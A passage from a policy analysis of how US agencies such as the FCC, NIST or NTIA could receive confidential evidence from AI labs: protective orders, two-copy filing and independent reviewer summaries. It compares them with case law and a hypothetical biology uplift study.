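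Access is limited to outside lawyers and experts who play no part in competitive business decisions, and their support staff. A nonprofit's own lawyers and experts count as outsiders, so an advocacy group does not have to hire a law firm. In its order for a rulemaking on rural broadband subsidies, the FCC also gave access to companies' in-house lawyers who took no part in competitive decisions.

This comes closest to solving the problem of secret evidence in a binding rule, because opponents can test the evidence and a court can read it. It might not fully satisfy the D.C. Circuit, though, because one of Pan's criticisms in the window-blind case was that the summaries had gone to a single party instead of the public. An agency would be safer if it published the critical results and used the order only for the supporting detail.

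A company's files often contain other people's secrets. When two pairs of cable and satellite companies wanted to merge, the FCC planned to let outsiders read their contracts with television networks. CBS, Disney and others objected because the contracts would also reveal their own prices. Judge Tatel (2015), in *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, accepted that outside readers could notice things the agency had missed and that the risks of disclosure appeared minimal. But the FCC's own policy allowed disclosure only if the information was a "necessary link in a chain of evidence", and the agency had shown only that it was relevant. The court cancelled the order. An AI lab's test report could contain a contractor's methods or a customer's data, so the contractor or customer would need notice and a chance to object.

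The FCC changed its policy four months later. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In the Matter of Applications of Charter Communications Inc., et al* (2015) complained that the FCC had again ordered the release of all "relevant" confidential information, under a protective order, while claiming only to clarify its rules. Ajit Pai, an FCC commissioner, objected that the change affected all types of proceedings, according to Next TV's *FCC Starts Clock on Charter-TWC Deal*. A lab might therefore want an agency to promise to keep its evidence under the terms in force when the lab files it.

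NIST or NTIA could not just copy the FCC's order, because the FCC's own regulations give it the authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires for disclosing business secrets. Another agency would need a similar regulation, or could make the company's consent a condition of filing confidentially.

Protective orders can also be slow. Under the 2023 order, a company has three business days to object to a reader, ten more to appeal if FCC staff reject the objection, and another ten to go to court if the appeal fails. Those periods total 23 business days, not counting the time the FCC takes to decide. NTIA's whole comment period on open-weight models was about that long. An AI agency would need a separate, later deadline for comments on confidential filings.

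### One biology test under four designs

In a hypothetical example, a lab that sells access to closed models tests a competitor's open-weight model. It recruits 200 people with no training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as growing a dangerous pathogen. All can use the internet, and half can also use the model. Of the 100 people with the model, 24 complete the task, compared with 12 of the 100 without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23.

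The lab has not published the test. Its file includes a technique for getting the most out of a model, which is a trade secret, and logs showing which laboratory steps the model helped with most, which are an information hazard. The file also shows that ten people in the internet-only group quit on the first day and that the lab counted them as failures. If they are excluded, 12 of the remaining 90 succeeded, and the difference between the groups falls to about 11 points, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

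An agency is now asking whether the government should restrict open-weight models.

| Design | What the agency learns | What rivals learn | What critics learn | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post everything | The lab thinks the model is risky | The same | The same | Nothing useful |
| Two-copy filing | The full file | A test exists, and perhaps its general result | The same as rivals | The same, unless the file leaks |
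| Protective order | The full file and outside experts' criticisms | Executives see the redacted copy; their outside lawyers and experts see the file | Approved readers see the file | The redacted copy, unless one of the extra readers leaks the file |
| Independent reviewer's summary | Checked results, without the logs | Checked results and the dropouts | The same as rivals | The model may help, but not with which steps |

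If the agency posts every comment in full, it has to tell commenters to leave out confidential information. The lab then writes only that its research raises concerns about biological misuse. The competitor can reply that the lab has a commercial motive, but neither can settle the matter without data. If the lab ignored the instruction and filed everything, critics could see the study's dropouts, but attackers could also see the laboratory steps.

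Under two-copy filing, officials can read the whole file and may notice the dropouts, but without help from the people most motivated to look. The competitor might face restrictions because of a test it cannot examine, which is the strongest form of the complaint that confidential filing allows secret lobbying. The redacted copy at least shows that the lab filed something, while a private briefing might leave no trace in the docket. The agency could also list every confidential filing with its author, date, subject and length, and invite the competitor to submit its own tests.

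Under a protective order, the competitor's outside statistician reads the file, finds the ten dropouts and tells the agency that the result may be due to chance. The lab replies that the people who quit really did fail. Officials can then weigh an argument they might otherwise have missed.

Letting more people read the file raises the risk of a leak. If each reader independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, an invented figure, the chance of a leak would be about 2.5% with five officials and about 18% with 40 readers. A pledge written to stop companies from copying one another is also a weak defence against someone who wants to cause harm. The agency should therefore keep the logs out of the order, or let a few vetted experts read them in a secure room without taking copies. It may have trouble finding experts who understand the subject and do not advise an AI company.

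An independent biosecurity team with no financial tie to either company reads the full file and publishes a summary. The summary gives the number of participants, the two success rates, the dropouts and the team's opinion of the method, but leaves out the laboratory steps and the lab's secret technique. Critics learn enough to dispute the statistics, though they have to trust the reviewer about the rest. The agency should choose the reviewer, since a lab might pick a lenient one. Agencies already share confidential business information with contractors, as the EPA (1994) noted when describing its daily work.

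Pan's doubts about summaries might apply to a binding rule based on the summary. But the D.C. Circuit has also said that agencies need not obtain and publish the data behind every study they use. That exception does not cover an agency that has the data and leaves it out of the record. The rule might be safer if the reviewer kept the logs, although a court could see this as a way around the disclosure duty if the agency had arranged it for that purpose.

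The agency could also restrict parts of the file to different degrees. It could publish the success rates and dropout figures, put the lab's technique under a protective order, and let only the reviewer see the logs, which are the most dangerous material. The competitor would still get most of what it needed to reply.

None of the four designs would reveal similar tests the lab left out, so the agency could ask for a list of every test the lab ran on the question, with dates and sample sizes. Here, use protection would make little difference because the lab is reporting on someone else's model, but it would matter more if the lab had tested its own.

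Small companies would find some of these designs much easier to use than others. The FCC estimates that 2,400 respondents spend a total of 4,300 hours a year on its confidentiality paperwork, or less than two hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Seeks Input on Streamlining Confidential Information Protection Paperwork*. A startup could probably manage that for a two-copy filing, especially if it could upload both copies and choose from a short list of reasons for secrecy. But it might have to pay an outside lawyer and a statistician to study hundreds of pages if it wanted to answer a large lab's evidence under a protective order. A reviewer's summary would spare it much of that cost if the agency paid the reviewer.
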